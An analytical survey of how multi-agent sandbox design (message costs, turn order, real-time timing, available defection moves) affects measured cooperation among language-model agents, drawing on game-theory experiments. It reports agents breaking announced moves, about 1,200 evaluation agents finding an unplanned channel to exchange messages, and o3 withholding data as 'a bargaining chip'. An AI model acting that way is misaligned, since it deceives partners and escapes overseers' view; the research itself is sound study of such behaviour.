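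Forced announcements can also be hard to interpret, because agents that break them may be either cooperating or defecting. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents each wrote a private plan, announced a move in turn, and then acted, for ten rounds. One of the six games is the Diner's Dilemma, where a group splits the bill equally, so each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish although all would be better off with cheap ones. Llama 4 Maverick broke its announcements 98.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 96.7%. But the Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 points, close to the 3.00 for full cooperation. The GPT agents did the reverse and earned 2.00.

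The same model's honesty also varied between games. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in a game where the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward, but broke 61.9% of them in a game where somebody has to volunteer at a cost. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

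In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) let the agents choose whether to send messages. The study followed up an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Five copies of a model each tried to predict eight hidden mathematical functions from a limited number of test points, and each was scored only on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned a message board, but it didn't mention other agents or give any reason to write to them.

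When all five agents had the same eight functions and eight test points for each, the 13 models differed widely in how much they posted. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing, while Claude Fable 5.1 posted about five messages per run, Google's Argon 4 about 29 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 35. Only three models gained much. Argon's score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 0.11 and Astra about 0.10. In one run, the Argon agents agreed to save their test points until they had a joint plan, whereas the Astra agents in the matching run shared results after using most of theirs.

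Fable agents typically checked an empty message board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. With 16 or 32 test points per function, no other agent ever read those posts, so counting messages would suggest communication that didn't take place. Sol agents kept talking once they found that the others had something useful. Shared tasks barely changed how many posts they wrote per run before reading a peer's message (3.6 against 3.4), but raised the number they wrote afterwards from 7.7 to 31.8.

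Eichhorn and colleagues then removed the board and left a note from a fictitious agent in a shared folder, asking for data. Sol and Astra answered by writing files in every run with four or eight test points. GPT-6 Luna never replied, though 149 of its 150 agents came across the note. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to make contact.

Nothing in this task rewards withholding or lying, so it measures willingness to communicate, not cooperation in a dilemma. It is still relevant to experiments that require messages, because their results include models that would have stayed silent if given the choice. Those experiments therefore measure the effect of requiring agents to talk, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of a channel that agents can ignore.

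When agents converse freely, they must also first agree on what their words mean. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden on each agent's map. The two had to agree on every move but could talk in any way they liked. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when one agent had both half-maps. Two copies of Grok 3 went wrong because one gave coordinates row first and the other read them column first. Results also depended heavily on which agent spoke first, and letting a stronger model open the conversation before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap.

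A designer can supply this common ground through the harness. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* examines Collab-Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook together. When the prompt explained how to collaborate, larger models did better, both with copies of themselves and with other models. Without that explanation, models struggled to work out how to collaborate, and larger models lost their advantage. A model's rank on this game therefore depends partly on how well it follows instructions for collaborating.

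In the original cooking game, sending a message is a move in which an agent gives its partner an operation to perform and attaches a note. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version without that move. Agents still delivered the dish in almost every episode, but the designers had also given both agents the full recipe and access to every station, so they had much less to ask each other for.

### Messages with a price

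Charging agents points for messages means fewer agents send them, but sending one shows that the agent expects something in return. Suppose that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, an agent's partner will cooperate until betrayed if it receives a message, and will always defect otherwise. An agent that plans to cooperate earns 10 points if it is trusted and can get 5 by defecting if it isn't, so the message is worth 5 points to it. An agent that plans to defect earns 7 points if it is trusted and 5 if it isn't, so the message is worth only 2. If sending the message took 3 or 4 points, only the agent that plans to cooperate would send it.

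*Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) reports a related experiment with people. Pairs played a stag hunt in which joint success paid each player 200 more than playing safe. Before moving, each player could choose whether to send a message naming a move. When messages were free, players used them regularly and usually reached the better outcome. When messages carried even a small charge, players sent far fewer but reached the better outcome about as often, most commonly by sending nothing and cooperating.

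Blume and colleagues explain this by what paying for a message would reveal. Nobody would pay for a message and then play safe, since playing safe without paying earns more. A player who expected both to play safe could therefore pay a little, be believed, and earn more. That makes it unstable for both to play safe without sending a message, and players who reason this way don't need to send one. When the charge exceeded 200, paying could never be worthwhile, and players fell back on the safe outcome. The channel therefore helped only when a player might sensibly use it.

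The result may not extend to larger groups. Blume and colleagues describe earlier work in which groups rarely voted to pay for communication and then failed to coordinate. They report a similar finding from *Coordination with decentralized costly communication* (Kriss, Blume and Weber, 2016), which used a game where the lowest contribution determines what everyone earns. In another game they describe, players held back from paying to send a message, hoping that someone else would.

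The economist Wilson charged group members for listening as well as for sending, and found that people communicated more than theory predicts when costs were high. Listening costs did more harm than sending costs, the reverse of the prediction. In *Cheap Talk is not Cheap*, Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros found that cooperative players earned more when talk was free. Given the same signals, they cooperated more readily when messages cost money, but free talk produced enough additional signals to outweigh this.

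Few experiments charge language models for messages. The token charge in *The Energy Society* applies to everything an agent writes, not to messages in particular. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents bid for the right to speak under a fixed budget and can choose a full message, a shorter one or silence, but the system is designed for solving tasks together and the agents have no reason to betray one another. Eichhorn and colleagues did not charge for posts. Neither did *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), where agents withheld or delayed information that teammates needed even though sending it was free. The paper lists communication costs and bandwidth among the factors it deliberately left out.

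A direct test would charge agents points to send messages in a social dilemma and change nothing else. For the repeated game above, theory predicts how agents should respond if they understand what a payment reveals. Both honest and deceptive agents should pay a fee below 2 points, only honest agents should pay one between 2 and 5, and no agent should send messages when the fee is above 5.

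## Moving at once, in turn or in real time

Agents can use messages to tell each other what they intend to do. An agent that moves later and can see the earlier moves knows what the others have done, without needing their promises. In many sandboxes, agents don't have this information. In GovSim, for example, all five fishers choose their catch before learning anyone else's.

A designer who makes agents move in turn must also decide whether later movers see the earlier moves. If they don't, each agent chooses with the same information as in a simultaneous game, and standard theory predicts the same behavior.

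### Two games played in turn

Suppose Row moves first in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma used earlier, and Column sees the move. If both care only about their own points, the outcome doesn't change. Column still gains a point by defecting, and Row expects this and defects too.

The order of moves matters a great deal if some players copy the first player's move. When Row moves first, it gets 2 points by cooperating with a player who copies and 0 by cooperating with a selfish one, while defecting earns 1 point against either. Even a selfish Row should therefore cooperate if more than half of its potential partners would copy its move.

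Moving in turn can raise cooperation above what the simultaneous game allows or reduce it to zero, depending on the mix of players. Suppose 60% of a population returns cooperation, and everyone who moves first picks the move with the higher expected payoff. Cooperating first yields an expected 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, compared with 1 point for defecting, so all first movers cooperate. Of the second movers, 60% cooperate in return, which makes 80% of all moves cooperative. If only 40% return cooperation, cooperating first yields an expected 0.8 points, so every first mover defects and the cooperation rate is zero. In the simultaneous game, selfish players would always defect, so the rate could reach at most 60% in the first population and 40% in the second.

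In the stag hunt, moving in turn helps even selfish hunters cooperate. The second hunter does best to copy the first, so the two no longer end up hunting different animals. The first can foresee this and goes for the stag. It still needs to be more than 75% sure that the second will respond sensibly, but it no longer has to guess what the second expects it to do. A higher rate of stag hunting under this rule would therefore not be evidence that the agents had become more generous.

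In larger groups, an agent's position in the turn order also matters. In Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game, each of five agents has 20 tokens and gets back 0.32 of every token in the pot. Suppose the agents contribute one after another in full view. Four of them copy the previous agent, or contribute if they go first, and the fifth cares only about its own tokens. The table shows the selfish agent's final tokens in each position, excluding its share of earlier contributions, which it gets whether or not it contributes.

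| Position of the selfish agent | Agents who will copy it | If it gives 20 | If it gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 32 | 20 |
| Second | 3 | 25.6 | 20 |
| Third | 2 | 19.2 | 20 |
| Fourth | 1 | 12.8 | 20 |
| Fifth | 0 | 6.4 | 20 |

The same agent would give everything in the first two positions and nothing in the other three, so researchers would call it a cooperator if they always put it first and a free rider if they always put it last. When agents in a sandbox move in turn, researchers therefore need to rotate them through the positions and report cooperation separately for each position.

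### What people do when they move first

In *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, Capra, Holt and Lin (2025) tested whether the order of moves matters when nobody can see the earlier ones. They had 108 people at colleges in California play each of four games once, without learning any results until the end.

Two of the games were versions of the traveler's dilemma. Two players each claim an amount between 4 and 8 in steps of 0.5, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gains 1 and the higher claimant loses 1. If both claim 8, each receives 8, but a player who expects the other to claim 8 can earn 8.5 by claiming 7.5. The same reasoning applies at every step down, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4. A high claim is the cooperative move, since both players do well if neither undercuts the other.

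Claims averaged 5.94 when players moved at once and 5.86 when they moved in turn without seeing each other's claims, not a significant difference. But the second average combines 5.57 for first movers with 6.14 for second movers. Of the first movers, 37% claimed the minimum, compared with 15% of second movers and 26% of players who moved at once. Knowing that they moved first seems to have made people more guarded, although it gave them no information.

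The evidence for this is modest. Capra and colleagues also compared each first mover's claim with the same person's claim in the simultaneous game, and found an average fall of 0.27 (p = 0.041). They used a one-sided test for a fall, although the theory they set out to examine predicted a rise. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

The other two games were versions of a trust game, in which an investor decides how much of an endowment of 4 to hand over, the experimenter triples that amount, and a trustee decides how much to give back. Investors handed over an average of 1.94 when they moved first and 1.98 when they moved second. Trustees returned an average of 5.52 when the investor moved first and 5.37 when the trustee did. Neither difference is significant. Capra and colleagues suggest that concern for fairness may outweigh any effect of timing in such games.

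Their review of older experiments found mixed results. In games with several equilibria, including public goods games with a threshold, people who move in turn without seeing earlier moves tend to settle on the equilibrium that the earlier mover prefers. Abele and Ehrhart (2005) argued that people who move at the same time feel more like a group and so contribute more. Their experiments with stag hunts and public goods games supported this. Moving in turn may therefore lower contributions when people cannot see earlier moves, even though visible moves make a stag hunt easier.

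Most software queries agents one after another even in a simultaneous game, but this order can affect a language model only if the prompt mentions it. Some prompts do, as in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), where four agents named Alice, Bob, Casey and David visit a moderator's room in alphabetical order to contribute to a public good. Each agent is told who goes before it and instructed not to engage with the other players until the moderator announces the payoffs. If they obey, they are in much the same position as Capra and colleagues' subjects. Alice also goes first every time, so any effect of her position can't be separated from an effect of her name.

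### A sequential game with extra incentives

In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) built a public goods game in which several language models take turns working on one task, such as a math problem or a piece of code. Each model produces an answer after reading either the previous model's answer or all the earlier ones. The last answer is the group's, and the task succeeds if that answer's score reaches a threshold B. Contributing means producing a better answer, which takes more computation.

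Each agent's reward is

− its cost + γ × (its own score)² ÷ B + (ρ ÷ n) × (final score) − P if the final score is below B.

Here n is the number of agents, and the designer chooses the other three constants. The bonus γ rewards each agent for the quality of its own answer, ρ sets how much the group's result is worth, and P is a penalty that every agent receives if the group fails. Liang and colleagues prove that if these constants are large enough, the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game onward. In that equilibrium, every agent contributes and the task succeeds.

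This result depends mostly on the theorem's conditions. One of them is that ρ ÷ n must exceed the highest cost to any agent of one more unit of score. The last agent's score is the final score, so that agent gains more from each improvement than the improvement costs, even without the bonus or the fine. In an ordinary public goods game, contributors get back less than they give. In Seyedin and colleagues' version, the multiplier would have to rise from 1.6 to more than 5 for them to get back more. With a multiplier that high, selfish agents would contribute whether they moved at once or in turn.

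Liang and colleagues also assume that every answer scores above zero, so an agent cannot contribute nothing, though they point out that a person in the same position could. They leave out the simultaneous game, in which agents see no earlier answers, because it doesn't fit their design.

After training on these rewards, groups of models did better than single models and other ways of combining models on four kinds of task. This supports using the rewards, training and shared drafts together, but it doesn't show what moving in turn contributes, because no group had the same rewards without taking turns. On some tasks, agents that read only the previous answer did better than agents that read all the earlier ones.

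### Direct comparisons of order

Researchers have hardly tested how moving at once or in turn affects cooperation among language models. A direct test would have the same models play the same social dilemma both ways, and there seems to be no published example. The nearest experiments either use only one order of play or measure something other than cooperation.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take a growing pot or pass. Taking ends the game and gives the taker 75% of the pot and the other player 25%. If nobody takes, the players split the final pot equally in one version and get nothing in another. In the version where they get nothing, a player maximizing their own payoff should take on the last move. The other player should therefore take one move earlier, and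 so on back to the first move, as long as the pot less than triples with each pass. The models differed more from one another than any one of them did between versions. Some took the pot less often as the second player than as the first, which suggests that position matters. GPT-5.1 was the most cooperative. It always passed in the equal-split version, but in the other it became much more likely to take in the second half of the game. The paper has no simultaneous version of the game to compare these results with.

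The cleanest test of speaking order comes from debates, in which agents exchange arguments before settling on an answer. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) teamed one strong model with two copies of a weaker one. The three models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds on each of 798 multiple-choice questions, and the majority answer at the end became the team's answer. The researchers ran each of ten such teams twice, once with the strong model speaking first and once with it speaking last.

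| | Strong model first | Strong model last |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements that ended with the strong model's answer | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Correct final answers | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The first row covers only questions that the strong and weak models answered differently on their own and for which the team then adopted one of their two answers. Changing the speaking order changed that figure by 21 percentage points but accuracy by just over two. Telling the strong model to be less agreeable when it spoke last recovered about 10 of the 21 points. All three agents had the goal of answering correctly, so the experiment measures influence rather than willingness to cooperate. But an agent that gives way to whoever speaks first will also do so when the first speaker proposes a bad plan or an unfair split.

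Other studies also find that going first affects who gets what more than how well the group does. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents with private calendars arrange meetings, the first speaker reveals more private information, but scheduling cost is almost the same for first speakers (1.84) as for the rest (1.86). In *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that opens a debate wins more often than chance. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports lower prices in simulated haggling when the buyer makes the first offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 1,080 negotiations for each order and finds that opening offers predict the final contract much better when the buyer starts than when the seller does. The advantage of going first may therefore depend on the agent's role.

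A proper test with language models would need three versions of the same game, in which agents move at once, in turn without seeing earlier moves, and in turn with earlier moves visible. Comparing the first two would show whether knowing the order alone matters, as it did for some of Capra and colleagues' subjects, and comparing the last two would show the effect of seeing the moves. Running both a stag hunt and a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would help explain any such effect. If visible moves raised cooperation only in the stag hunt, the agents would be behaving like selfish players who had needed reassurance that others would cooperate. If second movers also returned cooperation in the dilemma, they would be giving up points to do so.

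### Pricing algorithms that change prices together

Researchers have studied timing more closely in simulated markets, where two firms cooperate by both keeping prices high, as Wu and colleagues' firms did. Many of these studies use Q-learning, in which a program estimates how profitable each price is and updates the estimate after each trial. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) recounts that Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that such programs learned to keep prices high when they set them simultaneously, and that Klein (2021) found the same when they took turns. The two markets also differed in how demand responded to price, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of timing. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which uses neural networks and simultaneous prices, still lists sequential pricing as future work.

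In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) varied the timing of price changes within a single market. Two programs each change their price at random moments, and whenever one does, the other changes its price at the same moment with probability q, so they always move together at q = 1 and never at q = 0. The researchers measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit at competitive prices and 1 is the profit the two firms would earn as a monopoly.

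They tested three kinds of program, which differed in what they knew about the rival.

| What the program knows | Prices change together | Prices change separately |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rival | Collusion, if the program experiments little | Close to competitive |
| The rival's average price since its own last change | Strong collusion | Little collusion |
| The rival's current price | Strong collusion | Strong collusion |

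The programs in the first row cannot punish a rival, because they get no information about its prices. Conjeaud and colleagues explain the programs' high prices with a simplified market that has only a high and a low price. When both programs charge the low price, they earn poor profits and lower their estimates of its value. Each program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so its estimate for the high price stays the same. Eventually, at about the same time, both programs' estimates for the low price fall below those for the high price. Both then switch to the high price, and their profits jump. When the programs change prices separately, one switches to the high price while the other still charges the low one. The program that switched loses its customers, and its estimate for the high price falls again.

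To check this, the researchers let two programs change prices simultaneously 100,000 times and then made them change prices separately. Before the switch, the programs alternated between spells of high and low prices. Afterward, they failed to return to high prices together and ended up undercutting each other most of the time.

The last row is closer to the sequential games above. A program that sees the rival's current price can respond directly to a price cut, and these programs learned to punish cuts and then return to high prices, whether or not they moved at the same time. Klein's programs also reacted to the rival's current price, so his result fits this pattern. The effect of timing therefore depended on what information the programs had, and moving separately reduced cooperation for only two of the three kinds of program.

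Conjeaud and colleagues relate their results to petrol pricing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, and most academic studies point to higher prices as a result. Germany publishes station prices without fixing when they may change, and competition there increased. The two fuel markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

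It is also uncertain how far the simulations apply to language models. The synchronizing mechanism depends on a program that learns slowly and only from its own last price, but a language model can reason about why its rival has cut prices, or propose a price in words if it has a communication channel. The result for visible prices seems more likely to carry over, since it depends only on being able to respond to the rival's last move.

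### Fast and slow retaliation

In real-time games there are no turns, and players can change their moves whenever they like. The economists Friedman and Oprea studied a prisoner's dilemma in which people could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. According to *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, they found that people cooperated more when they could react faster, because retaliation came sooner and a defector had less time to profit.

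The payoffs in that paper's experiment show why. Each second, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5. Compared with mutual cooperation, a defector therefore gains 2 points a second until its partner responds, then loses 2 points a second if both keep defecting. If the response takes d seconds, defecting raises the agent's total only when fewer than 2d seconds remain. That is the last 10 seconds of the game with a 5-second delay, and the last 40 with a 20-second delay. By this reasoning, cooperation should keep falling as the delay grows.

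Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata paired copies of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 in 60-second games. Every second, the software showed each agent the current state and the last 15 seconds of changes, and prompted it for its next move. The agents exchanged no messages. Each change of move, such as a switch to defection, took effect and became visible to the partner after a set delay of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds. Both agents knew about the delay and had one instruction, to maximize their own reward. Their assigned personalities had the highest setting for agreeableness and neuroticism and the lowest for conscientiousness. The researchers ran ten games per delay and counted only the last 20 seconds of each.

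Mutual cooperation was most common without a delay. For both models, it fell substantially at delays of five and ten seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed, but exploitation, where one agent cooperates and the other defects, became more common as mutual cooperation fell. Since one agent was still cooperating in those cases, the drop would look smaller on a measure that counts each agent's moves separately.

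Nishimoto and colleagues explain the pattern by two effects that pull in opposite directions.

1. A longer delay makes defection more tempting, because the partner takes longer to respond. One agent wrote of its partner, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and defected again. The partner's response may simply not have arrived yet.
2. A longer delay also slows down the feuds that follow. These agreeable agents tended to copy the partner's last move and to return to cooperation soon after defecting. With a moderate delay their responses were often out of step, so that each was punishing the other just as the other had gone back to cooperating. With a long delay, fewer of these exchanges took place.

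They then wrote a simple program that copies its partner's last move with a probability of 80% or 90% and otherwise defects with a probability proportional to the delay. It produced a similar dip and recovery, which shows the explanation could work, but part of the recovery may come from how they set up the program. They multiplied the delay by 0.1 or 0.2 to get the probability of defecting. If they measured the delay in seconds, this probability reaches its maximum of 100% at ten or five seconds. Beyond that point only the second effect is left, so cooperation is bound to recover.

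A simpler possible explanation for the recovery is that the long-delay games ended before a feud could develop. With a 20-second delay, an agent's opening defection takes effect at second 20, the partner's response at second 40, and the agent's response to that at second 60, when the game is over. A five-second delay leaves time for 12 such steps. The agents' short memory could also matter. With a 20-second delay, an agent's switch to defection has dropped out of the 15-second record by the time it sees the partner's response, so the agent may not realize that it provoked the response. Nishimoto and colleagues could test both possibilities by lengthening the game and the record in proportion to the delay. If cooperation still recovered, their explanation would be much stronger.

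The assigned personality is another limitation, because the proposed cause relies on agents that forgive quickly and the experimenters told them to be agreeable. With only ten games per delay and one personality in the main experiment, the dip is more convincing than the recovery, because theory and the human evidence both predict the dip.

### When a slow agent looks uncooperative

Language models take time to produce an answer. A turn-based sandbox pauses until they do, but a real-time one keeps running, and an agent that is still working out its move looks the same to an observer as one that has chosen to do nothing.

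*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares turn-based and real-time play in a shooting game. On the cooperative level, four copies of a model have five minutes to collect coins while avoiding or destroying gun turrets. They cannot send messages, and the team is scored from 0 to 1. In the turn-based version, the game pauses until every agent has chosen an action. In the real-time versions, it advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and an agent that has no new action ready stands still.

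| Player | Typical response time | Turn-based | Every 250 ms | Every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Simple rule-based program | under 0.1 ms | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The two larger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, lead in the turn-based version but trail the two smaller ones at both real-time speeds. The rule-based program scores about the same throughout, so the game remains playable at full speed for a fast enough player. Part of the gap between models arises because Wang and colleagues accessed the larger models over the internet but ran the smaller ones on their own hardware.

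An action lasts only one step of the game. With 40-millisecond steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro needs about 81 steps to answer, so it acts in roughly one step out of 81 and stands still in the others. With 250-millisecond steps, it acts in about one step out of 13. A recording would show a team of four in which hardly anyone works, so slow responses could be mistaken for free riding.

The single-player level shows how much Gemini's score drops when no teamwork is involved. The score fell from 0.93 to 0.22 and then 0.16, so most of the drop on the cooperative level has nothing to do with teamwork. Teamwork may explain some of it, because the cooperative score fell further in proportion, to about a twentieth of its turn-based value, compared with about a sixth on the single-player level. Aids to coordination can lengthen the delay. Letting one copy of Gemini control all four characters improved the turn-based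 score, but it also raised the response time to 4.9 seconds, and at 40 milliseconds the advantage disappeared.

*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that depends entirely on conversation. Only one agent can see the bomb, and only the other has the manual for defusing it. In the real-time version, the countdown continues while the agents write. In the turn-based version, the agents alternate and the countdown stops while they write, but each turn by the bomb handler takes three seconds off it.

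Five models, each working with a copy of itself, attempted ten bombs with three or four puzzles each. In real time, they defused none in 50 attempts. With the clock paused, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 defused one each. Ten pairs of people, who could speak aloud, defused an average of 2.8 of the ten bombs in real time. The models did better on bombs with a single puzzle.

| Model | Defused, clock running | Defused, clock paused |
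|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| InternVL 3.5 38B | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| Average | 9.5% | 24.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash comes first with the clock running and a distant third with it paused. Three quarters of the attempts still failed when the models had unlimited time to write, so speed is only part of the problem. On the larger bombs, pausing the clock mainly changed how GPT-5.2 failed. Mistakes caused 10% of its failures in real time and 67% with the clock paused, because it no longer ran out of time first. Parekh and colleagues had switched off extended reasoning because in early trials models often spent more than 4,000 tokens per turn on it, which took about a minute. A model that reasons at length might do better with the clock paused and worse with it running.

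Neither game gives an agent any reason to betray its partner, so the low scores cannot reflect selfishness. In a sandbox that rewards betrayal, selfishness and slowness would be hard to tell apart. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) reports that some capable but slow models scored below zero in a real-time cooking game because they lost points for every order they missed. If a partner's meals had depended on those orders, an observer could have mistaken the models' slowness for neglect.

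Speed also changes how many chances an agent gets to act. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game that measures deception, agents act whenever they are ready. GPT-5.6 Terra typically took 2.4 seconds per turn and Grok 4.6 took 8.7, so Terra had a median of 13 turns per game and Grok had four. A count of offers or helpful acts per game would be about three times as high for Terra even if both models behaved identically on each turn. But results don't always follow speed. Agents without inside information walked into the game's deadly room in 33% of games with the fastest model, 25% with the second fastest and 39% with the slowest.

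In a game that tests restraint, slow agents could appear cooperative. In Janssen and colleagues' grid game, groups of people emptied a field of 210 tokens in about 90 seconds. Five agents that each needed 8.7 seconds to pick up a token could collect at most about 138 in the full four minutes. They could not empty the field however greedy they were, and a researcher who measured only how much of it survived would mistake their slowness for restraint.

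## Which ways of defecting the sandbox allows

A cooperation rate can reflect only the moves that the designer provided. When Seyedin and colleagues ran their public goods game without communication or a manager, the worst an agent could do was keep all its tokens. Qwen Plus did so in every round, and it would have scored zero whether or not it was willing to steal from the other agents. Claude shared its tokens but never had the option to steal, so a high score in such a game is evidence of generosity but only weak evidence that a model would refrain from stealing.

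GovSim's fishery comes closer to measuring restraint, but even there, no agent can steal fish that another has already caught.

### Giving when taking is also possible

Economists encountered this problem in the dictator game, where one player divides some money and the other has no say. Usually more than 60% of dictators give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money. Many economists took this as proof that people care about fairness. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) tested whether dictators would still give if they could also take money from the other player.

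Students at the University of Maryland each received $5, and the dictators received another $5. In the standard version, dictators could give their partner up to $5. In a second version they could also take $1 from the partner, and in a third they could take up to $5. A fourth version offered the same choices as the third, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. Each student played only one version, once.

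| What dictators could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer | Partner's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $6.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $5.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | $2.52 |
| Give, or take up to $5 (earned money) | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $4.00 |

Allowing dictators to take a single dollar halved the share who gave. That is hard to explain if dictators care only about how much each player ends up with. A dictator who gives $2 prefers $8 for themselves and $7 for their partner to a split of $10 and $5. Adding the option of $11 and $4 doesn't change that preference, so it should not lead them to give nothing. Yet some dictators seem to have made that switch. At the rate observed when dictators could only give, about 33 of the 46 would have given something, but only 16 did. The reported averages imply that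 about ten took the dollar, so several who would otherwise have given must have given nothing.

List suggests that dictators respond to what each choice signals. In the give-only game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice available, and the experimenter who has just handed over the money seems to expect a gift. Once taking is possible, a dictator can give nothing and still appear decent. Many dictators took less than they could, so List doesn't conclude that people are simply selfish. When the money was earned, 31 of 47 dictators neither gave nor took.

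Other explanations are possible. The option to take may lead dictators to think all the money is rightfully theirs, or people may dislike taking money more than they enjoy giving it. List's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The effect is well supported. Bardsley had found it earlier, in work published in 2008, with dictators who could give up to seven units or take up to two. Drouvelis (2023), in *Dictator giving and taking*, also found a significant fall in average giving among 165 dictators in Botswana. But the effect depends on who receives the money. Livingston and Rasulmukhamedov (2023), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games When the Recipient is a Charity*, replicated List's result with anonymous recipients but found that gifts to a charity stayed about the same when dictators could take from it.

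### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* instead removes the incentive to defect. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks any number of times. Sending is free, and the sender keeps a copy. Each finished task earns its owner $10,000, but every agent is prompted to maximize the whole group's revenue.

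The best policy is to ask every holder for whatever is missing, answer every request and submit each task once it is complete. Each task takes two rounds, one for requests and one for submission, so 10 agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of that total, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. A low score could mean that agents refuse to help or that they play badly, so the researchers automated each side of the exchange in turn.

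- With automatic requests, the software asks for every missing piece on each agent's behalf, and the agents decide whether to send it. A low score suggests unwillingness.
- With automatic answers, the software truthfully fulfills every request, and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit. A low score suggests incompetence.

| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
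|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at requesting what it needed. The pattern was reversed for o3, which played almost perfectly when the software answered its requests but very badly when it depended on other copies of itself. The researchers conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were able to cooperate but chose not to.

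For o3-mini, this conclusion is doubtful. Automatic requests should have raised its score or left it unchanged, but the score fell from 50% to 17%. When o3-mini agents wrote their own requests, they answered 95% of them truthfully, a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4's 88%. With automatic requests they still answered 77%, but they submitted only 61% of their completed tasks, down from 95%. Forgetting to submit their own tasks doesn't withhold help from other agents. The software repeated the automatic requests every round, which may have overloaded the agents' prompts. Only 0.1% of o3-mini's private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with 39% of o3's, which also suggests confusion more than refusal.

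The case against o3 is stronger, although it too left many completed tasks unsubmitted. It answered only 60% of requests in the normal game, and in one note it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When the researchers paid senders $1,000 per piece, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best policy in the prompt raised it only to 63. GPT-5-mini's output was higher with the policy spelled out (157 tasks) than with the bonus (137), so part of its problem may have been that it didn't know what to do.

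A cleaner test of willingness would automate submissions as well as requests. Each agent would then decide only whether to send a piece when asked.

It should also count lies separately. Agents learn from the prompt that they can change the value of a piece before sending it, which halves the revenue of any task that uses the altered piece. A sender can therefore do harm in this sandbox at no loss to itself, but the published response rates combine silence, delay and false values into a single shortfall.

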